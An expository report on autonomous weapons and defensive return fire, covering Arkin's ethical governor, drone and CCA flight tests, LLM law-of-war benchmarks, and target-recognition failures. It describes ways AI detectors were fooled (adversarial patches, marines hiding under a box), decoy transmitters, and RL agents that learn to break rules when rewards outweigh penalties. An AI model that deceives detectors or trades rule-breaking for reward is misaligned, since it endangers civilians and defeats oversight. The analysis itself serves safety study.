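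In the second zone, the drone found a convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. No prohibition ruled out every attack, and one obligation, "Enemy convoys must be engaged", applied. The software first tried the GBU-12, a bomb to which the designers had assigned a 90% chance of stopping a small convoy. Some release positions would have damaged the hospital, which the law prohibits. Others would have damaged the apartment building, too much harm for a target of this importance. The software then found a position that spared both buildings, and it approved the attack even though the bomb might kill people in the taxi.

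Moving the aim point could not have protected the taxi if it was close to the convoy. In the designers' example figures, the bomb kills combatants up to 1,000 feet away and non-combatants up to 2,000 feet away. The bomb must therefore land within 1,000 feet of the convoy to destroy it. If the taxi was also within 1,000 feet of the convoy, it would be at most 2,000 feet from the explosion.

A Hellfire would have been much safer for the taxi, since its assumed danger radius for non-combatants was only 20 feet, but it had a 20% chance of stopping the convoy. If each shot succeeded independently, firing all four Hellfires would have stopped the convoy about 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴). A commander might have preferred that to a weapon with a 90% chance of success that would kill the taxi's passengers. The algorithm doesn't compare these options, because it moves to a smaller weapon only when the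 larger one exceeds the harm limit.

### Holding fire when the target is uncertain

Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, gives several reasons why robots might eventually follow the law better than soldiers do. The most important for defensive responses is that a robot does not have to protect itself when it cannot identify what it is looking at, so it has no need to "shoot first, ask questions later", and a commander can sacrifice it. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, go further and argue that a robot needs no appeal to self-defence and should put civilian lives ahead of its own existence.

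A simple calculation, which is not Arkin's, shows how much this could change the certainty required. Let p be the probability that a transmitter near the village belongs to the radar guiding the missile. Firing at the wrong transmitter kills C civilians, while failing to fire at the right one kills L people on the aircraft's side. Firing has the lower expected loss of life when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, or equivalently when p is greater than C / (C + L).

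Suppose a mistaken shot would kill two civilians. If two crew members would die without the shot, the required certainty is 2 / (2 + 2), or 50%. If the aircraft is empty and its owner values it at a hundredth of a life, the required certainty is 2 / 2.01, or 99.5%. The formula is not part of the law, but it shows why a threshold copied from a crewed aircraft would be far too low for an empty one.

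The formula also assumes that the return shot would save the aircraft. In the radar case, the two missiles arrive together, so the shot may save nothing. If so, L is zero, and no degree of certainty could justify the shot as protection for the aircraft. There may still be good military reasons to destroy the radar, but they do not depend on the aircraft being under attack.

A designer who accepts Arkin's argument would therefore have the aircraft evade, jam and, if it could, shoot down the missile, but would not oblige it to strike the radar when only the aircraft was under attack. The aircraft would have to strike the radar only when the radar threatened people who could not get away, and the required certainty would stay the same once a missile was in the air. The American standing rules of engagement describe unit self-defence as an obligation as well as a right, so a programmer who copied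 that wording into the governor would get an aircraft that had to shoot back whenever no prohibition stopped it.

The argument supports uncrewed aircraft more than automation, because the operator of a remotely piloted aircraft isn't in danger either and so can also hold fire. To show that software would do better than that operator, Arkin needs his other arguments. He points out that a robot feels no fear or anger and could combine information from many sensors much faster than a person. He also thinks a robot need not be prone to scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. He cites the *Vincennes* shooting down the Iranian airliner as a partial example. Speed is the most persuasive of these arguments when only 25 seconds are available.

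Removing the crew from an aircraft does not guarantee restraint. The threshold for firing is adjustable, and a commander who is short of aircraft, or is operating one worth $176 million, might lower it.

### What the simulations assumed

The simulated drone had the facts it needed. It had identified the soldiers and the convoy with high confidence, and its software had data on the hospital's location, the effects of each bomb and the importance of the targets. Arkin and his co-authors acknowledged that accurate identification was a major assumption. Their demonstration showed that software can apply a set of rules consistently to facts that people have supplied, but it could not show that an aircraft can establish those facts for itself in a war.

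Missing information about civilians is especially dangerous in this design because it makes an attack more likely. The rule protecting hospitals blocks a shot only if the software has evidence that a hospital is nearby. If the map omits a village clinic and the sensors do not recognise it, the rule has no effect. A safer rule for automatic return fire would require positive evidence that the area is empty, so the aircraft would hold its fire over a village that nobody had surveyed.

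The funeral also shows that a simple rule can give a sensible answer for the wrong reason. The software blocked the attack because of the cemetery, not any civilian mourners. In an open field, the rule would not have applied, and the decision would have depended on whether the harm estimate included the mourners. The rule is also stricter than the law in one way, because the law does not protect enemy soldiers merely for being near a cultural site.

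The convoy's military necessity of 2 came from people too, so it could go out of date like any other value set before take-off.

The governor checks only lethal actions, so it would not assess the danger to passengers if an aircraft evaded a missile by diving through an airline route. It also does not control a missile after launch, so fulfilling the duty to cancel an attack would require separate software in the missile or a data link to it. The governor handles repeated fire well because it gathers the evidence again for each proposed attack. A second shot at the radar would need new approval, and the governor would block it if the sensors could recognise that the crew were wounded.

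### Criticisms and Arkin's replies

Arkin concedes much of the technical criticism. His list of "daunting problems remaining" includes turning international law into a form a machine can reason with, distinguishing combatants from non-combatants, and making clear who is responsible for the machine. He expects a robot to behave more ethically than human soldiers, though not perfectly.

For the human side of this comparison, he relies heavily on a 2006 report by the US Army's Surgeon General on troops in Iraq. About 10% of the soldiers and marines surveyed reported mistreating non-combatants, by hitting them or damaging property unnecessarily. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect, and troops with high levels of anger were more likely to mistreat them. These figures come from ground troops who met civilians face to face, so they are weak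 evidence of how a drone operator would treat a radar signal. A fairer test would compare the software with trained operators who had the same sensors, maps and time.

Other critics doubt that anyone can write the rules down. Arkin, however, told Robohub that his group's logic "doesn't have to be deep" because the rules are explicit in many cases. Just Security's *Ronald C. Arkin*, a synopsis of his 2009 book, reports his view that battlefield ethics are easier to build into machines than ethics for other settings. This is true of a ban on attacking hospitals, but much less true of "excessive" harm. The prototype's limits show the difficulty, because somebody has to decide in advance what counts as "medium" damage and when a target justifies it. Human Rights Watch's objection that proportionality is more than balancing quantities applies directly to the prototype's table.

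The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly be blamed for a war crime by a truly autonomous weapon. To keep responsibility with people, Arkin's group built a prototype "responsibility advisor", through which someone assumes responsibility before the mission starts. The governor blocks lethal force until someone has done so. This leaves a useful record of who activated the aircraft, but that person still cannot foresee everything it will meet.

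The design also gives the operator two overrides, one to stop a shot that the software would allow and one to permit a shot that it has blocked. The second could correct an obvious mistake, such as a map that labels a barracks as a hospital. But it also lets a person overrule a correct refusal, so the governor cannot guarantee lawful conduct.

Sparrow later reviewed the dispute in *Robots and Respect* and concluded that the case for calling these weapons evil in themselves was weaker than critics had sometimes claimed, but strong enough to justify prohibiting them. A moral objection based on respect carries most weight when a machine aims at people, and is hard to apply to shooting down a missile, which has nobody aboard.

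Communications of the ACM found no indication of whether the Defense Department would use the governor. In a 2013 interview with The World, Arkin said he foresaw machines working alongside troops on highly specialised tasks, not "robot warriors sweeping across the countryside". Missile defence is one such specialised task.

### Later attempts to formalise rules of engagement

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes turning rules of engagement, targeting orders and mission plans into legal documents that software can execute. A legal officer would review each one, and a registry would record the exact version of the software that the reviewers approved. If the software changed later, the next check would detect the change and withdraw or narrow the software's permission to act. This would help with the overnight update to a library of radar signals, which might otherwise reach the aircraft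 without anyone reviewing it.

The proposal is less convincing in its claim that the software would apply the commander's judgement to every engagement "at the speed of the system", because at that speed the software can apply only an instruction the commander gave earlier. The paper uses a fictional search-and-rescue drone as its example and leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

Another approach gives a language model the rules in ordinary English. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) describes a system for running military missions, including security at a checkpoint. The software retrieves the relevant rules for the model, and a second language model checks the first model's decisions. The checkpoint mission's ten rules of engagement forbid violent force unless sensor evidence confirms hostile intent, and require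 "defensive monitoring" when intent is ambiguous. Unlike Arkin's design, they do not let an operator override the safety rules.

These rules are sensible for a checkpoint but would work badly in the radar case. One limits the system to observing and reporting whenever it suspects that non-combatants are present. Taken literally, it would stop the aircraft from shooting down the missile, or even from turning away, because there are villagers below. A language model might infer that the rule was not meant to prevent this. But if the model may depart from the wording whenever it seems unreasonable, the written rule guarantees little. Separate rules for evasion, jamming, interception and strikes on the ground would work better for aircraft.

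### Combat agents that learn by trial and error

Arkin's governor checks actions that another program has proposed. In recent research, such programs often learn by trial and error in a simulator, earning points for success. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) describes earlier work in which agents learned to plan attacks on missile sites with strike aircraft, jammers and decoys. It also discusses three projects that used the same family of simulators as its study. To the authors' knowledge, none of the three treated rules of engagement or limits on losses as explicit constraints.

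An agent that is only penalised for breaking a rule may still break it if the reward is large enough. Suppose an agent earns 100 points for destroying a radar and loses 30 for hitting a house. It will learn to hit the house whenever that is the only way to destroy the radar, because it still gains 70 points. A constraint removes that option, whatever the reward. The paper also criticises planners based on language models because they produce plans quickly but give no tested probability that a plan will break a stated limit. A commander would need that figure before trusting such a plan near a village.

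Designers can also restrict learning to one part of the aircraft's behaviour. In *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026), a learned program controls how a simulated F-16 engages enemy fighters beyond visual range. Existing decision rules still control the rest of its behaviour, including collision avoidance and reactions to threats. In one test set-up, two pairs of F-16s fight at constant altitude, and only the leader of one pair uses the learned program.

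This division makes defensive responses easier to check, since engineers can inspect the rules for evading a missile. But the learned part controls the engagement, which raises most of the legal difficulty. Training on a fight between four fighters also doesn't teach the program caution about airliners or villages. It would need either training that included civilians or a separate check, like the governor, on its decisions to fire.

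### Language models and questions of law

Several recent tests measure how well language models answer questions about the law or follow it. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) uses 519 prompts based on the law of war, rules of engagement and the Pentagon's Joint Ethics Regulation to test 21 commercial and open-source models, measuring their accuracy and how often they refuse to answer. It reports substantial differences between the models and "systematic failures in alignment" with military doctrine. The Joint Ethics Regulation covers matters such as gifts and conflicts of interest, so a good overall result would not by itself show that a model answers targeting questions correctly.

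*WARBENCH* (2026) stress-tests models in extreme military situations to expose gaps in how they handle international law. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) has models choose a series of actions as a crisis develops, and examines the legal and moral risks of those choices. It contrasts this approach with a 2025 study by Mavi and colleagues, who gave models unlawful targeting orders and counted how often the models refused. A model that refused every order would get a perfect score on that test, so the test also needs lawful orders, including some that look suspicious at first. A series of choices is closer to combat, because an early decision can change which later ones are lawful.

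In *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs*, Thais, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) tested language models on human rights law, a field neighbouring the law of armed conflict. They used realistic scenarios annotated by human rights lawyers and other professionals. The models' overall scores ranged from 0.339 to 0.577, and their scores on individual legal tasks ranged from 0.025 to 0.774.

This spread matters more for weapons than the overall score does, because a model that identified the right rule but could not apply it to the facts might still get a decent average, and an aircraft relying on it could fire unlawfully. The scores do not measure performance on the law of armed conflict, which has different rules, and newer models may do better. The scores would also be easier to interpret alongside those of lawyers who had answered the same questions without help.

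### From a written answer to a decision in flight

A written question about whether an attack would be lawful usually supplies the facts that are hardest to obtain in combat, such as that an enemy radar stands 40 metres from a house with six people inside. The aircraft in the radar case starts with a radio signal, an estimated direction and perhaps a few seconds of video. It must find the house, work out whether anyone is inside and choose between two transmitters before it can assess whether an attack would be lawful.

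Errors at each stage compound. Suppose the aircraft identifies the right transmitter 90% of the time, correctly estimates the number of civilians present 90% of the time, and then gives the right legal answer 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, it gets all three right only 77% of the time. Perfect legal reasoning would raise this only to 81%.

Written tests are also too small to rule out rare mistakes. Even if a model answered all 519 questions in a test correctly, and the questions were a random sample of real situations, its true error rate could be as high as about 0.6% (three divided by the number of questions, at 95% confidence). At that rate, an aircraft would make about six mistakes in 1,000 such decisions. But test questions are not a random sample of real situations, especially when an enemy is trying to create confusing ones.

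*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that criticisms of one type of military AI do not always apply to another. Likewise, a language model's score on a legal exam is not evidence about a missile interceptor that contains no language model, and even a high score does not show that the model can control a weapon. The exams are more relevant to software that helps people before take-off, for example by checking draft rules of engagement for conflicts with the law. A lawyer would then have hours to find the software's mistakes.

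To test whether software can return fire lawfully, researchers could feed it recorded sensor data in real time, with some civilians missing from the map and some transmitters imitating military radars. Officers and military lawyers would work from the same data under the same time limit. The researchers would count unlawful shots separately from lawful shots that the software or the people failed to take, because when an aircraft has no crew, many more failures to fire than unlawful shots are acceptable.

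## Tests of automated combat aircraft and their ability to identify threats

In 2005 two uncrewed X-45A jets flew test missions in California while simulated missile sites switched on around them. Boeing had built the jets for the US Air Force and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). One of their intended missions was to attack air defences, which would have put them in much the same position as the aircraft in the radar case.

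### The X-45A trials of 2005

The X-45As planned their own routes, evaded threats and chose which of the two should attack, but a person on the ground decided whether the attack went ahead. On 4 February 2005 the pair were on patrol when they received an alert about a simulated anti-aircraft site. Their software compared their positions, fuel and simulated weapons and chose the attacker. According to the Air Force Test Center's *X-45A Joint Unmanned Combat Aerial System Performed Weapons Release Test*, that aircraft changed course and the ground pilot then consented to the attack. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Boeing X-45A J-UCAS* describes a 2005 mission in which the aircraft avoided an unexpected missile site and planned an attack on it, and the operator checked the plan before they carried it out.

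The software had more freedom over routes. On the 52nd flight, several simulated missile radars came on and the aircraft planned a new route to stay out of their lethal range. Boeing (2005) described this as an autonomous reaction, but said the operator "always managed" the simulated attack that followed. The programme ended that August with a mission in a test area of 30 by 60 miles. Space War's *Two Boeing X45As Complete Graduation Combat Demonstration* reports that the pilot approved the software's route before the aircraft entered the area, and that they then evaded a simulated threat that appeared without warning.

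DARPA's statement on that last mission, reproduced in DefenceTalk's *X-45A J-UCAS Completes Test Flight Program* (2005), lists "determining which targets were off-limits" among the completed tasks. The aircraft probably did this by applying labels that people had supplied, since planners had identified the radars and launchers beforehand and the threats were simulated. Applying labels correctly is useful, but it is much easier than finding out that an unlabelled radar belongs to an airport, so the mission was probably only a limited test of distinction.

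### AI pilots in the X-62A

The Air Force long kept machine learning out of flight-critical systems because it thought the risk too high. It relaxed that restriction for the X-62A, a modified F-16 whose safety pilots can disconnect the AI. DARPA had first tested AI agents in simulated F-16s, where they beat human pilots five times out of five. Defense News (2024) notes that those agents had not yet learned to obey safety limits, combat training rules or weapons engagement zones, the areas where they were allowed to shoot.

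Live flights began in December 2022, with simulated weapons and simulated opponents. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems but some differences from the simulation results. In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a real F-16 with a human pilot. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour and that the safety pilots never had to disconnect the AI during the dogfights. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, DARPA's programme manager would not tell reporters who won because the results were classified.

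By then the agents had also trained on what the Pentagon called "ethical requirements". DefenseScoop (2024) quotes these as combat training rules, engagement zones and clear avenues of fire. An agent that obeys these rules will not shoot outside its zone or through a friendly aircraft. It could still shoot at an airliner that had strayed into the zone, unless it had another way to identify the airliner.

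The X-62A trial most relevant to defensive responses took place in late 2025. In a project called Have Remy, students at the Air Force's Test Pilot School and engineers from Lockheed Martin trained agents to evade missiles. For each test, the crew took off manually, picked an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and pressed "go". The agent then flew the jet against a simulated missile until the jet escaped, was hit, or exceeded a safety limit. Defense One (2026) quoted a Lockheed executive as saying that the pilot "didn't have to do anything" when the warning came in.

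A fighter pilot would recognise most of the manoeuvres, such as rolling upside down and pulling, or weaving, but some were unfamiliar. To turn left, for example, one agent banked right and pushed, so the crew floated in their seats while the jet flew round the outside of the turn and into a dive. An aircraft with no crew can do this without causing airsickness, but near an airline route, other pilots would find an unfamiliar dive harder to anticipate.

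The participants wanted to know whether behaviour learned in simulation would carry over to a real jet, and all of them thought it had. They told Aerospace America that escaping every missile was not the aim, and that in some scenarios no aircraft could have escaped. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports over 100 test points. Have Remy is good evidence that software can fly an evasion once it has a warning, but the test supplied the warning, so it provides no evidence about whether the warning would have been right.

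A trial in 2026 used a real sensor instead of simulated target data. The X-62A carried an infrared pod that tracked a live T-38 training jet and passed the data to an AI agent, which flew the aircraft into position to intercept. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that the agent flew 27 intercepts in eight flights. Using a real sensor was an advance because sensor data contain gaps and noise that simulated data may lack. But the sample is small, so even if all 27 intercepts succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence.

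DARPA and the Air Force have since begun flying other F-16s that an AI agent can control. D'Urso (2026) explains in *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* that a cockpit switch moves each jet between human and AI control, and the pilot stays "on the loop". This arrangement suits an experiment, but tests of it show little about supervision from the ground, where a jammed link could prevent the supervisor from switching the jet back to human control.

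### Missile shots by uncrewed fighters

Drones had fired missiles at other aircraft long before these programmes. In 2002 a remotely piloted Predator fired a Stinger missile at an Iraqi MiG-25, which then destroyed the drone. The aircraft that Turkey, Australia and the United States tested in 2025 and 2026 are much closer to fighters than the Predator was, and air forces intend many of them to accompany crewed jets. The United States calls this type Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA).

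| Aircraft and date of shot | Target | Source of the target's position | Who ordered the shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kızılelma (Turkey), November 2025 | Flying target drone | Unclear: its own sensors or crewed F-16s | Unclear: someone in an F-16 or on the ground |
| MQ-28 Ghost Bat (Australia), December 2025 | Flying target drone | A crewed F/A-18F | An operator aboard a crewed E-7A |
| YFQ-44A Fury (US), July 2026 | Digital | A simulated track | A human operator |
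| YFQ-42A Vengeance (US), November 2026 | Digital | Simulated | A human operator, under the rule for all CCAs |

The Kızılelma's missile hit its target almost head-on. TWZ's *Turkey’s Fighter-Like Kizilelma Drone Shot Down Aerial Target With Radar-Guided Missile* notes that five F-16s took part and that any of them might have found the target or controlled the drone. A separate test gives better evidence about the drone's own sensors. According to Bayraktar Tech, the drone's radar locked on to a crewed F-16 and sent the jet's position and speed to a missile under the drone's wing, and a simulated shot scored a hit. Baykar, the manufacturer, says it delivered the first three aircraft in November 2026 (Linnemann 2026, *Türkei*).

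The Australian test is the best documented. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) confirms that the Ghost Bat destroyed a jet-powered target drone. The crew of a Super Hornet identified and tracked the target, and their aircraft, the Ghost Bat and an E-7A, a radar and command aircraft, shared the data. The Ghost Bat adjusted its position and waited for authorisation from the E-7A. Boeing (2025) called this an "autonomous weapon engagement". The Aviationist's *Boeing’s MQ-28A Ghost Bat Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM at Target Drone* (2025) describes the Ghost Bat as a platform that released a weapon using other aircraft's data. This description is more accurate because people chose the target and approved the shot, which made the Ghost Bat a semi-autonomous weapon in the Pentagon's terms.

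In the first American shot, software aboard the Fury received a track, an operator told the aircraft to engage it, and the aircraft fired "as instructed", the manufacturer told Trevithick (*YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*, 2026). The missile was real, but there was no physical target. General Atomics' Vengeance repeated the exercise in November, firing a missile from an internal bay. *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (DefenseScoop, 2026) describes that target as digital too. The Air Force ordered both types in June 2026 and wants more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade.

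The U.S. Air Force's account of the July shot, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, states that CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator can decide to release a weapon. It also quotes a general saying the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". These statements are consistent if a person orders each shot and the software handles the steps that follow, but they would conflict if the "parameters" came to include a whole area or class of targets. Taken literally, the first statement also rules out shooting down an incoming missile automatically, since that is a weapon release too.

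European industry has so far contributed a test of joint autonomous flight. Baykar and Italy's Leonardo flew M-346 jets alongside the Kızılelma and presented the details at the Farnborough air show in July 2026, according to Haberler's *Baykar ve Leonardo'dan tarihi insanlı-insansız uçuş testi* (2026).

### Flying well and identifying correctly

These trials tested whether software could plan a route, manoeuvre, hold a formation, pass data to a missile and release it safely. Their published results contain no figure for how often an aircraft mistook a lawful target for an unlawful one, or the reverse.

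In two of the tests, the target was a friendly aircraft. The X-62A intercepted an American T-38 trainer 27 times, and the Kızılelma carried out a simulated shootdown of an F-16 from its own side. The software behaved correctly both times because the testers had told it which aircraft was the target, so neither test showed whether it could identify a threat. In combat, accurately tracking a friendly jet and firing at it would be a disaster. The two American F-15 pilots who shot down Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq in 1994 flew competently and their missiles worked, but they had mistaken friendly helicopters for enemy ones.

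For safety, the American shots also took place in secluded airspace, away from airliners and civilian radars, so they did not test whether the software could tell these from threats. A test of distinction would have to include them, at least as recorded signals or simulated tracks, and score the aircraft for leaving them alone as well as for finding the enemy. The Air Force could do some of this at Emerald Flag, the exercise that both CCA types are due to join in December 2026, but a spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the service would release only limited details.

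Better flying may even make poor identification more dangerous, because an aircraft that reaches a firing position in seconds does not give its operator the time a slow drone would to notice that it has misidentified a radar. The two abilities therefore need to improve together.

### Target recognition on familiar and unfamiliar data

Automatic target recognition is software that finds and classifies objects in sensor data. For decades researchers have tested it on MSTAR, a public collection of radar pictures of military vehicles that American government laboratories gathered in the 1990s. In the usual test, a program sorts the pictures into ten types of vehicle. *Target Classification Using the Deep Convolutional Networks for SAR Images* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2016) reports a program that classified about 99% of the pictures correctly.

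That score is less impressive than it looks because the test pictures closely resemble the training pictures. They show mostly the same individual vehicles on similar ground, from 15 degrees above the horizontal instead of 17. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Noncausality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured how much each part of a picture contributed to the classifier's answer. They found that classifiers relied partly on the ground around the vehicle, because the background for each vehicle type had a recognisable texture. Such a classifier would do worse with the same vehicle on different ground.

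The US Air Force tested an experimental program designed to detect missiles on the ground. Its first data came from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an angle, and later data came from a different sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead. Tucker (2021), in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, quotes Major General Daniel Simpson's estimate that the program was right perhaps 25% of the time with the later data, although its confidence was 90%.

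The gap between the system's confidence and its accuracy matters more than the low accuracy itself. A system that reported low confidence when its identifications were unreliable could hold fire or request help. Arkin's ethical governor depends on accurate confidence estimates. With its minimum certainty set at 90%, it would have accepted identifications that were wrong three times out of four.

Controlled experiments support Simpson's informal example. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) compared several methods of estimating a classifier's confidence as the test data became less like the training data. Accuracy fell, and the confidence estimates became less reliable with every method. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks worked best. Good calibration on familiar data was a poor guide to calibration on altered data,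 so a commander cannot rely on a system's confidence estimates in unfamiliar conditions just because they were reliable in testing.

Weather can cause the same kind of failure. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) added artificial fog, snow, frost, blur and other damage to ordinary photographs. A standard network classified about 76% of the clean pictures correctly, but averaged about 39% on the damaged ones. Larger networks with more varied training have since recovered much of this loss, so the figures are not a limit on current systems, but they show why a test report needs separate results for bad weather. Weather can also block the sensor's view completely. Barrie and colleagues record that drones played little part in the battle for the city of Susha, in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, because conditions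 were poor.

A radar receiver works better than a camera in cloud, but it too can pick up unfamiliar signals. Crews can change a radar's transmission pattern, and hills can reflect its signal so that it seems to come from somewhere else. Software exposed only to a radar's peacetime signals may not recognise those its crew reserves for war.

Designers can make a system detect unfamiliar conditions as well as targets. The Have Remy tests included monitoring software that compared the agents' behaviour in the air with their behaviour in simulation, though Lockheed Martin mentions this only briefly. For automatic return fire, such a monitor should be able to withdraw permission to shoot while leaving evasion and jamming available. An unnecessary strike beside a village may kill people, whereas an unnecessary evasion usually wastes fuel and time.

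### Decoys and deliberate deception

Fog does not try to fool anyone. An enemy does, and can look for whatever mistake a classifier is most inclined to make.

Some deceptions hide a real target. In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) placed patterns over aircraft in overhead images. A pattern that covered only a small part of an aircraft could stop detection software from detecting it, though a person would still see an aircraft with something odd on top. The researchers could study the detectors when designing the patterns, which an enemy may not be able to do.

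Cruder methods can also fool a detector. *Four Battlegrounds* (Scharre, 2023) describes a DARPA exercise in which a detector trained on people walking missed all eight US Marines who tried to approach it. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree.

In the radar case, the legal problem comes from false transmitters, like the one behind the clinic, whereas missing a hidden launcher is mainly a military problem. A false transmitter does not have to look like a radar vehicle to fool an aircraft that detects only the signal. Results from test ranges where no one tries to deceive the aircraft therefore give an upper estimate of its performance in war. Having a separate team build decoys and try to make the aircraft hit them would give a more realistic estimate.

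### How many alarms are real

As with the peacetime radar locks, most alarms can be false when real threats are rare, but a second sensor can change that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in every 200 radar contacts is a real threat. The classifier catches 99% of threats and wrongly raises the alarm for 1% of harmless contacts. Over a long campaign the aircraft meets 20,000 contacts:

| | Contacts | Alarms from one sensor | Alarms when two independent sensors agree |
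|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 100 | 99 | 98 |
| Harmless contacts | 19,900 | 199 | 2 |
| Share of alarms that are real | | 33% | 98% |

With one sensor, only 99 of 298 alarms are real, or about one in three. An aircraft that fired at every alarm would attack about two harmless radars for each hostile one, even though it would classify 99% of radars correctly.

The last column shows the effect of adding a second sensor with the same accuracy, such as a camera that detects the radar vehicle. The aircraft treats a contact as a threat only if both sensors identify it as one. The camera rejects 99% of the 199 false alarms, leaving about two. It also rejects one of the 99 real threats, which is a small loss when nobody is aboard.

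The improvement depends on the two sensors making independent errors. Suppose half of the 199 false alarms came from decoys that had a convincing transmitter and also looked like a radar vehicle. Both sensors would misidentify those, so about 100 false alarms would remain alongside the 98 real ones, and only about half of all alarms would be real. Two programs trained on the same pictures can also make the same mistakes, even when no enemy is trying to deceive them. If cloud hides the ground, the camera can't confirm an alarm, so the aircraft must either hold its fire or rely on the other sensor, whose alarms are usually false.

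Waiting for a launch can also make alarms more reliable. Suppose the aircraft sees a missile rise from a launcher near two transmitters, one of which must be guiding it. The chance that a given transmitter is the right one rises from 1 in 200 to 1 in 2, and an alarm from the same classifier is now correct 99% of the time, up from 33%. Cutting false alarms tenfold without waiting, from 1% to 0.1%, would have raised that figure only to 83%.

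This favours software that treats a radar signal as a reason to evade and doesn't consider shooting at the ground until there is a launch. This conclusion still depends on the classifier's 1% error rate holding for the other transmitter. If the enemy put that transmitter there as a decoy, the rate could be far higher, and the test report would not show it.

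## The record of automatic defences and autonomous drones in service

Armed forces have let machines respond to attack for decades, mostly to protect crewed aircraft, ships and bases. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) traces the American effort to automate air defence to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945. Unlike the aircraft in the recent flight tests, the systems that followed have fired in war, with friendly aircraft and airliners nearby.

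### How each system responds

| System | Trigger | What the machine decides | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flares and jammers on aircraft | A missile's exhaust or a hostile radar signal | When to release flares, or which jamming signal to send | How much to automate, and in some modes each release |
| Anti-radiation missile in self-protection mode | A threatening radar signal | Which radar is most dangerous, and how to steer towards it | Whether to fire |
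| Phalanx gun on ships | A fast object heading for the ship | Whether the object fits the profile, and when to fire and stop | Whether to switch on automatic fire, and whether to halt it |
| Aegis on ships | A radar track that meets conditions the crew have set | In automatic mode, which tracks to engage and when | The conditions and the mode; in other modes, each shot |
| Patriot on land | A track that moves like a missile or hostile aircraft | What the object is; in automatic mode, when to fire | The mode, and whether to approve or stop a shot |
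| Harpy loitering munition | A signal that matches a listed enemy radar | Which radar to hit and when | Where to send it, and whether to launch it |

Flares often have to work within seconds, since a shoulder-fired missile averaging 600 metres per second covers 3 km in five seconds. Sensors on the aircraft detect the ultraviolet or infrared light of the missile's motor, and a computer releases burning flares to draw the missile away. With the American ALE-47 dispenser, the crew can release flares by hand, approve a release the computer has selected, or let the computer release them automatically. Radar jammers compare an incoming signal with a stored library and transmit the response listed for it. A false alarm usually wastes a few flares, although a flare released very low could start a fire on the ground.

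The self-protection mode of the American HARM, an anti-radiation missile, closely resembles the return shot in the radar case. The aircraft's warning receiver detects the radars around it, ranks them by danger and passes one signal to the missile. The pilot decides whether to fire, but nobody can recall the missile after launch. In April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a HARM fired at a Yugoslav radar flew into Bulgaria and hit a house in a suburb of Sofia, though nobody was hurt. NATO said the pilot had fired in self-defence after the radar locked on.

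Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that protects a ship from missiles that have got past its other defences. Its computer checks whether an object has the speed and course to hit the ship. The gun is effective only to about 1.5 km, which a missile flying at 300 metres per second covers in five seconds. In practice, the crew's main decision is whether to switch on automatic fire.

Even with this simple trigger, a weapon can fire at the wrong object. In February 1991, during an Iraqi missile attack, the battleship *Missouri* released chaff, strips of metal that confuse radar. The Phalanx on a nearby American frigate, the *Jarrett*, fired at the chaff and hit the *Missouri*, mainly because of a machine error. In a 1996 exercise, the Phalanx on a Japanese destroyer shot down an American A-6 that was towing its practice target. Investigators blamed an officer who had ordered the gun to fire before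 the aircraft was out of its path.

Aegis and Patriot have a much longer range, so their crews usually have more time. Both entered American service in the 1980s. According to Work, they have automatic modes because a large raid could overwhelm human operators. Crews can quickly return them to human control, which Work considers especially important when friendly aircraft are nearby. An Aegis crew can set conditions in advance, such as a minimum speed and a range of headings, and let the ship fire at any track that meets them. In less automatic modes, the system recommends a target and fires only when someone orders it to.

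Harpy can strike even if nobody has attacked it or its owner, so it is an offensive weapon, although it attacks the same target as the aircraft in the radar case. A footnote in Jensen describes the newer Harpy NG, which can circle for up to nine hours over an area chosen by a person and attack radars that match its settings. By the end of that flight, the information the commander relied on could be nine hours old. The radar crew can stay safe by keeping their radar off, which may be all the attacker wants.

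### Why these weapons have met little legal objection

Most of these systems aim at equipment or, like flares and jammers, do not normally attack anything. Their triggers are also narrow. Few civilian objects fly straight at a warship just above the waves at 300 metres per second. Phalanx fires only close to the ship it protects, usually over water, and its crew can stop it. Governments have also included exemptions for such defences in their policies on autonomous weapons.

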